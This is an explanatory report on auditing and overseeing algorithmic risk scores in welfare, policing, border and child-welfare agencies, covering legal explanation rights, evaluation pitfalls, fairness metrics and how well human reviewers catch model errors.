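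Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors more freedom without releasing the data. An owner could supply an imitation model and dataset for auditors to develop their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real model and data. This resembles Amsterdam's arrangement and requires the same trust. Auditors could avoid needing that trust by working with the real system in a secure room on the owner's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

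### Rights to an explanation

A person with a high score has different legal rights from an auditor. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly serious effects. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so having an official sign off each score might not exempt an agency from the rule.

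The dispute over the €10 phone contract shows how hard this right can be to use. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts that the company told the customer only that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this inadequate. When she asked Vienna's authorities to enforce that decision, they refused, saying the company had already told her enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling.

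An expert appointed by a second court listed what the woman who had been scored would need: the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union required, more generally, an explanation that she could understand and use to challenge the decision. It also ruled out national laws that, like Austria's, generally deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

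Even a full answer would have covered only one customer, so it could not have shown whether the company scored women or migrants differently. Data protection authorities are better placed to find out, because under the GDPR they can demand all the personal data and information they need for their work. One of them could have rerun Amsterdam's tests on the original records.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk list includes many systems for public benefits, policing and border control. Unlike the GDPR's rule,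 Article 86 covers decisions that are only partly automated, so it could help someone whose file an official had reviewed. It applies only where EU law does not already give the same right, and other laws can restrict it.

The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems through an amending law that came into force in July 2026 (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so people may get little use from it before those dates.

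### Passenger records and state secrets

The Court of Justice has limited the technology that can be used to screen airline passengers for threats. EU law requires airlines to give governments their passengers' booking records, which authorities compare with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria for terrorism and serious crime. In June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court upheld this system but interpreted it narrowly, according to an article from Cambridge University Press (2023).

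The Court held that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, "without human intervention or review". *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes this passage and notes that the Court then discussed the opacity of AI. The worry was that a passenger who can't find out why a program picked them may be unable to challenge the result. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) relates this to the right to effective judicial protection.

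It isn't clear how much machine learning this rules out. Another Verfassungsblog article calls the passage ambiguous and reads it as allowing learned criteria only under very strict conditions. The passage plainly excludes a model that rewrites its own rules while in use. A model like Rotterdam's, which people retrain once a year and could review before each release, might satisfy the wording. But if nobody can explain why its 500 trees flagged a particular passenger, the Court's concern about opacity would still apply. A short rule list would avoid both problems.

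These rights are weakest for the most secret systems. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so people flagged by a European version of SKYNET would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The Act would apply if the police used the same system for ordinary crime. The GDPR does not cover national security work either, and it allows governments to restrict people's rights by law for defence and public security. Judges or parliamentary committees may still be able to examine such systems under national law. Journalists usually have to rely on leaks, as they did for SKYNET.

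## Testing scores against what turns out to be true

The journalists who audited Rotterdam's model could not measure how often it was wrong because they did not have the labels. Developers have labels and usually publish results from a test set, but the model often performs worse once an agency uses it.

### Why good test results don't last

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common faults. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent real cases, and 73% used information that would not have been available in practice.

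Using such information is called leakage, and it is easy to do by accident. Suppose the customs office's records have a column for broken seals, which officers fill in after they open a container. The column would predict contraband very well in old records, but it is blank for any unopened container. Analysts can also leak information by trying 20 thresholds on the test set and reporting the best result, because this fits the threshold to the test set.

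Leakage can also occur when the training data includes cases from later than the test cases. Suppose smugglers switch from false floors to hollow tiles in July. If the analysts pick their test cases at random from the whole year, the training data will include some hollow tiles, and the model will recognise the ones in the test. In real use, the model would have had to classify the first hollow tiles without any examples in its training data. A fairer test trains the model on cases from January to June and tests it on cases from July to December. Arp and colleagues note that several earlier studies found malware detectors overrated because researchers had mixed past and future samples.

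They also measured the effect of unrepresentative data on DREBIN, a well-known method for detecting malicious Android apps. In one dataset, 10,000 harmless apps came from Google's app store and 1,000 malicious ones came from Chinese stores. DREBIN caught 96% of the malicious apps in that dataset, but 85% when the malicious apps also came from Google's store. With the mixed-store data, one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so the model had partly learned which store an app came from, a shortcut like those that Trustee exposed in network detectors. The problem was much harder to see in the accuracy figures, which fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

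Even the second test inflated DREBIN's precision, because one app in 11 was malicious. Precision was 93% with that mix, but the same error rates would give about 12% if only one app in 1,000 were malicious.

A weak test can also make a complicated model look necessary. Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from neural networks, computes 115 features for each packet of network traffic. On a recording of one attack, it caught 88% of the malicious packets at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counted the packets in each ten-second window, and the rule caught 99.6%. The attack in the recording was so conspicuous that counting was enough. Detecting a quieter attack might require something like Kitsune, but this test couldn't show that.

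Several of the same researchers later helped repeat the review for language models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 and found at least one of nine faults in each. In 65% of the papers, test data had leaked into the training data or probably had. More than half of those cases were only probable, since companies rarely disclose what they trained a model on. In an experiment on detecting software vulnerabilities, leaking a fifth of the test data raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.08 to 0.11.

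Most of the papers also did not give the exact version of the model used. To see whether this mattered, Evertz and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-4 to find hateful tweets. One caught 82% of them and another 41%. An agency that rents a language model could therefore lose half its detections when the supplier updates the model, even if the threats stay the same.

A model that nobody changes can also get worse because the cases change, which is called drift. Smugglers abandon a method once officers know about it, so the old warning signs stop working. If smuggling simply becomes rarer, the model may still rank containers well, but its probabilities will be too high. The customs office can watch for drift by checking each month whether about a quarter of the containers with scores near 0.25 hold contraband. But that check covers only containers that officers open. If smugglers find a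 method that gets low scores, officers may not open those containers, and the monthly figures may look as good as before.

### Checking the cases nobody flagged

The remedy is to investigate a random sample of the cases the model cleared. Suppose an agency scores 100,000 people and flags 10,000, and its investigators find 1,500 real threats among those flagged. The agency then picks 300 of the 90,000 unflagged people at random, investigates them as thoroughly as the flagged people, and finds three threats.

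Three in 300 is 1%, which suggests that the model missed about 900 threats among the 90,000. The estimate is rough, because a different 300 people might have included one threat or six. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.21% to 2.9%, or roughly 190 to 2,600 missed threats. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, a sample of 300 would contain three or more threats only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the top, three or fewer would be equally rare.

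The agency can now estimate the model's catch rate, which it could not have done from the flagged cases alone. If the model missed 900 threats, it caught 1,500 out of 2,400, or about 63%. Across the interval for missed threats, the catch rate ranges from 37% to 89%. A sample of 3,000 with 30 threats would narrow the estimate of missed threats to between about 600 and 1,300.

Finding no threats in a small sample is only weak evidence that the model missed few. If it had missed 900 people, a random sample of 300 would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

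An agency can learn more from the same effort by sampling some scores more heavily than others. It might check 200 of the 10,000 people just below the threshold and 100 of the other 80,000. Each person in the first sample then represents 50 people and each in the second represents 800, so the agency must weight the results accordingly. The results are also good training data, because investigators didn't pick the sample on a hunch.

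The objection to checking a random sample of unflagged cases is that it means investigating people whom nobody suspects. Opening a few hundred extra containers costs money, but a home visit to a random welfare claimant intrudes on that person just to produce a statistic. An agency could use a less intrusive check, such as comparing documents it already holds. To make the comparison fair, it would have to use the same check on a sample of flagged people. Investigators also shouldn't know who was flagged, since they might search harder for problems in those people's files.

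### Amsterdam's trial

Amsterdam tested its welfare model more thoroughly than most cities do before relying on it. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants while rejecting a larger share of those it investigated. The model also had to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than caseworkers.

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so the city could check the flags without relying on the old investigation labels. Lighthouse Reports doesn't say whether the experts knew that the model had flagged the files. If they did, some may have been inclined to agree with it. The evidence on missed cases was weaker still, because an unflagged application counted as correctly cleared if caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate.

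The city measured bias as the share of all the people in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because needless investigations do harm, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the existing human process was.

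The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data. In an invented example, 60 of 100 past cases involving non-Western applicants are labelled "investigation worthy", compared with 40 of 100 involving Western applicants. The developers count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western cases as 1.25. They do the reverse for Western applicants. After weighting, half of each group's cases carry the label, so features that reveal nationality are less useful for predicting it.

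After the city reweighted its data, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants almost equally. The city did not try to correct other biases. The original model had been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the reweighted model widened that gap.

The results looked good enough for a live pilot. The City of Amsterdam promised in the Dutch government's register of algorithms to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for its citizens. From June to August 2023, the model screened every incoming application, and this time a flag led to a real investigation.

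The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations went up instead of down, and each was about as likely to find something as under the old process. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

The low threshold explains the extra investigations well enough, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. The reweighting may have corrected for a difference in the old records that was smaller among new applicants, which would push the model too far the other way. Chance may also have contributed, since a three-month pilot leaves fewer cases in each group. Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error for the differences. The correction worked on one set of applications but failed on the next, and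 the city learned this only because it kept measuring the results.

### Why error measures conflict

Amsterdam's choice of measure mattered, because other reasonable measures gave a different picture of the same model. These are the figures that Lighthouse Reports gives for the version before reweighting:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
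| Wrongly flagged, as a share of harmless applicants (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Even the most careful design could not have eliminated all of these differences at once, and a short derivation shows why.

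Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. It contains pN real cases, and the model flags TPR × pN of them. Let PPV, short for positive predictive value, be the precision. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N harmless people gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

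A group's false positive rate depends only on its base rate, precision and true positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ too. The one useful exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly.

Amsterdam's figures fit the formula. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of harmless non-Dutch applicants. Harmless people were therefore 17.68/43.88, or 40.3%, of non-Dutch applicants, which puts that group's base rate at 59.7%. The same calculation gives a base rate of 47.0% for Dutch applicants.

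| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.48 | 0.89 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| TPR | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Product (FPR) | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The products had to match because every row comes from the same counts. The formula is more useful for working out what a correction could achieve. If the model had been as precise for Dutch applicants as for non-Dutch ones, and had caught the same share of real cases, its false positive rate for Dutch applicants would have been 26.3%, and almost the whole gap between the two groups would have remained.

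The formula rules out equality on all measures at once when base rates differ, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together. The formula therefore doesn't prove Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another.

Both base rates, 59.7% and 47.0%, are far above the 7% of welfare recipients whom the old process flagged, so they are not good estimates of how common problems are. If caseworkers were quicker to call a non-Dutch applicant "investigation worthy", part of the difference between the two rates came from their judgments.

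### ProPublica and Northpointe

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS. In 2016, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, the news organisation ProPublica reported significant racial disparities in the scores of defendants in Florida. ProPublica compared false positive rates and found that, among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had labelled Black people as higher-risk more often than white people. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, responded by comparing precision. It said the labels meant the same thing for both groups because similar shares of Black and white defendants with high scores went on to have a new arrest.

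The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used the formula above to explain how both could be right. Suppose that everyone is either high-risk, with a 60% chance of a new arrest, or low-risk, with a 10% chance, and that the court's software flags all the high-risk people and no one else. Each group has 1,000 people, with 500 high-risk people in group A and 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
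| Flagged, with a new arrest | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, with no new arrest | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, with a new arrest | 50 | 80 |
| Not flagged, with no new arrest | 450 | 720 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 10% |

A defender of Northpointe's measure would point out that the software treats people with the same risk identically. To lower group A's false positive rate to 10%, the court would have to stop flagging about 340 of the group's 500 high-risk people, and about 200 of those 340 would be arrested again. The court could instead flag low-risk people in group B until the rates matched, but that would harm group B without helping anyone in group A.

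ProPublica's measure is how often people who would not have been arrested again are labelled high-risk. Such people are three times as likely to get that label in group A as in group B, and it helps them little that the label is equally precise in both groups. If police arrest people in group A more readily for the same behaviour, the equal precision in Northpointe's measure partly reflects how police make arrests.

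The right measure depends on what the court does with a flag. A judge will mainly want the score to mean the same thing for everyone if a flag leads to a place in a drug treatment programme, but the burden on people who would have done nothing wrong matters much more if it keeps them in jail. Arithmetic can't settle the choice, but a court that demands equality on one measure should know what it is giving up on the others.

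### Predictions that police mostly ignored

Testing a prediction is harder when people act on it, because a patrol may prevent the burglary that the software predicted. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, avoided this problem by accident. They paid for predictions from Geolitica, the company formerly called PredPol, but told journalists that they had rarely, if ever, used them to direct patrols.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes the journalists' test. Between February and December 2018, Geolitica produced 80 predictions a day for the city. Each covered one type of crime, one police shift of nearly 12 hours and one box about 500 feet square. The journalists removed the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the box during the shift, which left 23,631. They then looked for reported crimes that matched each prediction's type, box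 and shift, enlarging the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Share of predictions that matched a crime | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that a prediction matched | 20 | 8 |

Across all the types of crime that Geolitica predicted, it anticipated 34 of 336, or about 10%.

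The success rates are tiny partly because there were so many predictions. If each crime had matched only one prediction, the 336 crimes could have made at most about 1.4% of the predictions come true. The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Based on a rough calculation, that comparison seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles. At any moment, about ten of the enlarged boxes for robbery and assault were active, covering roughly 2% of the city, and 14% of those crimes fell inside them. The burglary boxes covered about 4% of the city, and 7% of burglaries fell inside them.

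Predicting crime better than random guessing is not much of an achievement, because crime is so concentrated. One study in Seattle found half of all reported incidents on 4.5% of the city's blocks. The software has to predict better than a map of last year's crimes or an officer who knows the area, and The Markup's test made neither comparison. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which stopped using the software, wrote in 2019 that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

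The test covers one small city and only reported crimes. Other evidence is mixed. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) describes a field experiment in which software identified risky places better than crime analysts did, and patrols guided by it reduced crime. Developers of predictive policing software co-authored that study. In a separate trial, patrols sent to blocks with a high predicted risk did not reduce property crime.

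### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police ranked people instead of places, and the first evaluation of their list tested its effects rather than its accuracy. In March 2013 the department gave district commanders a list of 426 people it considered at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The model behind the list had two inputs. One was how many people arrested alongside the person had later died by homicide. The other was the number of homicide victims one step further away, who had been arrested alongside one of the person's co-arrestees.

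Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation studied whether being on the list changed what happened to people. The police refused to choose the names at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 other people with at least one of these links. They estimated each person's chance, q, of being listed from age, arrests, risk score and other records, and gave each unlisted person a weight of q/(1 − q). Someone with a 50% chance counted as one person, and someone with a 10% chance counted as about a ninth of a person. The weighted group closely resembled the people on the list, and the researchers adjusted separately for the remaining differences.

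Over the following year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. Police staff had also adjusted the list using their own intelligence, so they may have added people they already had reason to suspect, and weighting can't correct for a difference that isn't recorded in the database.

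After the list appeared, the city had about four fewer homicides a month. The researchers found similar falls when they tested other dates for the list's appearance, including earlier ones, so the fall was probably part of an existing trend.

The list had little chance of preventing many deaths. Only 16% of the city's homicide victims that year had any recorded link to an earlier victim, so the model had no basis for identifying the other 84%. Commanders received no specific instructions about what to do with the names. More than two-thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers observed at police management meetings did not mention the list.

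By the time RAND published this evaluation, the department was already using version 5. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). By then the list had grown from a few hundred names to scores for almost 400,000 people, including everyone arrested in the previous four years. The scores could include someone arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour but left out gunshot victims with no arrests.

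The inspector general called the scores unreliable, meaning that they were not a sound basis for police work, but did not test how well they predicted shootings. The department had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so they did not reflect anything people had done, or stopped doing, in that time. Some records showed criminal activity after the person's death. Others listed more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. Arrests also raised a person's score even if a court had acquitted them, and people the police contacted because of their scores could face harsher charges at their next arrest. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

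### When an accurate score does no good

*Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022) used Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot in that period. The model predicts shootings instead of arrests, which depend more on whom the police choose to pursue.

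Even so, accuracy only creates an opportunity to help. Let p be a person's risk, H the harm if the event happens, r the share of that risk which a visit removes, and C the cost of the visit, including any distress it causes. The expected benefit is

p × r × H − C.

If officers have nothing useful to offer, r is zero and each visit does net harm, however accurate p is. The value of r can be negative if being seen with the police puts someone in danger. The people at highest risk may also not be those a visit can help most.

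The right action also depends on which event the model predicts. The first version of Chicago's list estimated who was likely to be killed, yet the clearest result of using it was more arrests for shootings. A correct prediction that someone will be a victim is a reason to offer them protection, but a much weaker reason to treat them as a suspect.

Measuring r requires an experiment that randomly assigns who gets help. Researchers ran such an experiment on READI Chicago, a programme that offered men paid work and therapy. NBER's *Combating Gun Violence with Job Opportunities and Therapy* reports that an algorithm referred some of the men, outreach workers referred some, and others were leaving jail or on parole. Between 2017 and 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 2,456 of them to the programme or a control group and followed them for 20 months.

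Across all the men, the programme did not produce a statistically clear change in the study's main measure of serious violence. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, by Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, reports much better results for men referred by outreach workers. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and they were victims of these crimes 43% less often. The researchers had decided to examine this group before they saw the results, which makes a fluke less likely, but it is still one of three groups in a single trial. The falls were concentrated among the men in this group with higher predicted risk. The outreach workers may have known who was ready to accept help, which the police records behind the risk scores could not show.

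## What human reviewers catch and miss

Reviewers of a threat classifier's alerts improve on the model only if they can tell its correct alerts from its false ones, and in many experiments people could not do this reliably. Agencies hope reviewers will add knowledge that the model lacks, as Chicago's outreach workers may have done.

### What a good reviewer is worth

The security agency's model flagged 90 real threats and 9,999 harmless people. If a reviewer clears 95% of the harmless people and wrongly clears 10% of the threats, she passes on 81 threats and about 500 harmless people, so precision rises from 0.9% to 14%. At five minutes per alert, reviewing all 10,089 alerts takes her about 840 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work.

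The reviewer also wrongly dismisses nine of the 90 threats the model flagged, so the share of the 100 threats caught falls from 90% to 81%. But she spares 9,499 harmless people from further action. Leaving aside her time, the review is worthwhile unless missing a threat is more than about 1,055 times as bad as acting against a harmless person.

The gain depends heavily on how she works:

| How she reviews the alerts | Threats passed on | Harmless people passed on | Precision |
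|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Judges every alert herself | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Trusts the score for half the alerts and judges the rest | 86 | 5,250 | 1.6% |
| Passes on 30% of alerts, using only what the model used | 27 | 3,000 | 0.9% |

In the third row, she is as skilled as in the second, but deferring to the score half the time removes almost all the improvement in precision. The last row assumes that the model has extracted everything useful from the phone records, so her review is no better than discarding 70% of the alerts at random. Real models leave some useful information unused, but she usually needs another source, such as a phone call or a case file, to add much.

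### People and models, alone and together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments in which people made decisions with a model's advice. It measures differences in performance with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

People with AI advice did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but overall they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

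Two experiments used the same design, and in each the model was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model's advice. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice.

A simple identity helps to explain these figures:

final accuracy = model's accuracy + share of cases where the person corrects an error − share where the person spoils a right answer.

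People checking the AI's answers introduced four more errors than they corrected per 100 hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they introduced per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the advice. This is plausible, but their analysis did not test it.

The pattern seems to hold for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The analysis also left out simple predictive models, which include many threat classifiers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the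 agents' work. Still, it reached much the same conclusion as the earlier analysis from almost entirely different studies.

These averages are useful for two separate questions. An agency deciding whether to give its staff a model should compare staff who have the model with staff who don't, and those who have it usually do better. An agency relying on staff to catch the model's mistakes should compare the reviewed decisions with the model's own. The reviewed decisions are often worse, especially where the agency bought the model because it predicted better than its staff. But results varied widely between experiments, so an average is a poor guide to how any particular office will do.

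### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The best evidence that experienced staff can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the screen marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override this.

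For a time, the software wrongly set some of the model's inputs to zero, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with what workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the model's introduction.

The workers used the model but did not always follow it. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the calls that qualified as mandatory on the recalculated scores, up from 58% before. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

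Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The visits suggest that these were good decisions, because social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, but only 15% of the other investigated families.

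De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records in a separate system, where the correct data remained. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed, and people hired later might rely on it more.

The fault made it possible to test whether workers could notice a score based on wrong inputs. The study shows much less about whether they would notice mistakes a model makes when its inputs are right. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a worker who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong. But the result is more relevant to working agencies than most laboratory results, because these workers were making real decisions about children and nobody had told them to look for errors.

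### Reasons can persuade without informing

Showing reviewers why a model gave its answer may improve their decisions without helping them spot its mistakes. People in earlier studies made better decisions when they saw explanations, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their results.

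They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. In some cases, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer.

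On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either, at 89%. Adding an explanation of the answer made no significant difference (88%). On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

The book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so they may have learned to distrust it. They could learn this quickly because the researchers told them after every answer whether they were right. A reviewer of threat alerts may wait months to find out whether a decision was right, or may never find out.

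The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations. These results may not conflict, because the 2026 finding compares people who have AI with people who don't. Explanations that only persuaded people to follow the AI would increase that gain whenever the AI was more accurate than they were. The 2026 finding is also exploratory, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without them in other ways.

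Readable models can cause a similar problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people without special training to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people could see how the model calculated its prediction from two or eight features.

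The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overestimated the price of an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the calculation, including the bathroom figure, were less likely to correct this error than people who could not. The researchers repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US average and got the same result.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. People who could see the calculation also corrected the errors better in an experiment where they had estimated every price before seeing the model. An agency could likewise warn reviewers about cases unlike the training data and ask for their own judgment before showing the score.

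The case for readable models still holds despite these results, because an auditor with time to study the bathroom figure could find the fault and fix it for every apartment. But a reviewer working through a queue of alerts has a different job, and more information on the screen may make it harder.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Military operators have made fatal mistakes both by trusting machines and by overruling them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that failures in a Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Accepting a machine's output over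 contrary evidence is called automation bias, and rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had a few seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

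People who knew little about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little. But their measure counts every change, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible.

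Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They estimated that in the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in about 8% of rounds with bad AI advice, compared with 18% for the earlier group. These estimates adjust for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

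That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the public got 52%. The adjustment should account for some of this, but the two groups may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how hard they tried.

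Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that the cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading. Only about half of all rounds had correct advice, so the cadets would have rejected nearly 90% of it. The count probably includes rounds where they had already given the right answer and kept it, which would record agreement with the AI as rejection of its advice.

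### Rules that require a reviewer

Many governments permit decisions based on algorithms as long as a person oversees them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind. Washington State, for instance, lets agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions if there is "meaningful human review".

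Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. He thinks the policies therefore do harm by making faulty tools look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can also blame the employee who approved the decision.

The Allegheny County study is the strongest evidence here against the first part of his argument. Workers in the study often noticed wrong scores, and a fully automated system would have acted on every one. But they had the caller's account, the original records and previous experience. A rule that only requires a human to approve each decision doesn't ensure that reviewers have any of these. Someone with five minutes and a screen showing a score of 0.70 would also satisfy the rule, but would be much less able to notice a wrong score.

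Under Green's proposal, people could still oversee the algorithm, but the agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, which controls the data and can run the tests. Allegheny County's results could support such a case, but only for its own hotline.

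There are also reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Green notes that people expect officials to respond to individual circumstances, which a fixed formula can't do. A welfare officer might leave a family alone after a death, even though the model correctly predicts an error in their paperwork. An experiment that measures accuracy would count this as the officer's mistake.

### Testing the reviewers

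An agency can check its own reviewers, most easily by recording the override rate, which is the share of alerts that reviewers clear. The rate means little by itself. If reviewers clear 5% of alerts, the model may be excellent or they may be approving almost everything. To interpret the rate, the agency needs to know the model's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. At the security agency, less than 1% of alerts are correct, so a reviewer who clears only half of them must be approving alerts on at least 4,950 harmless people.

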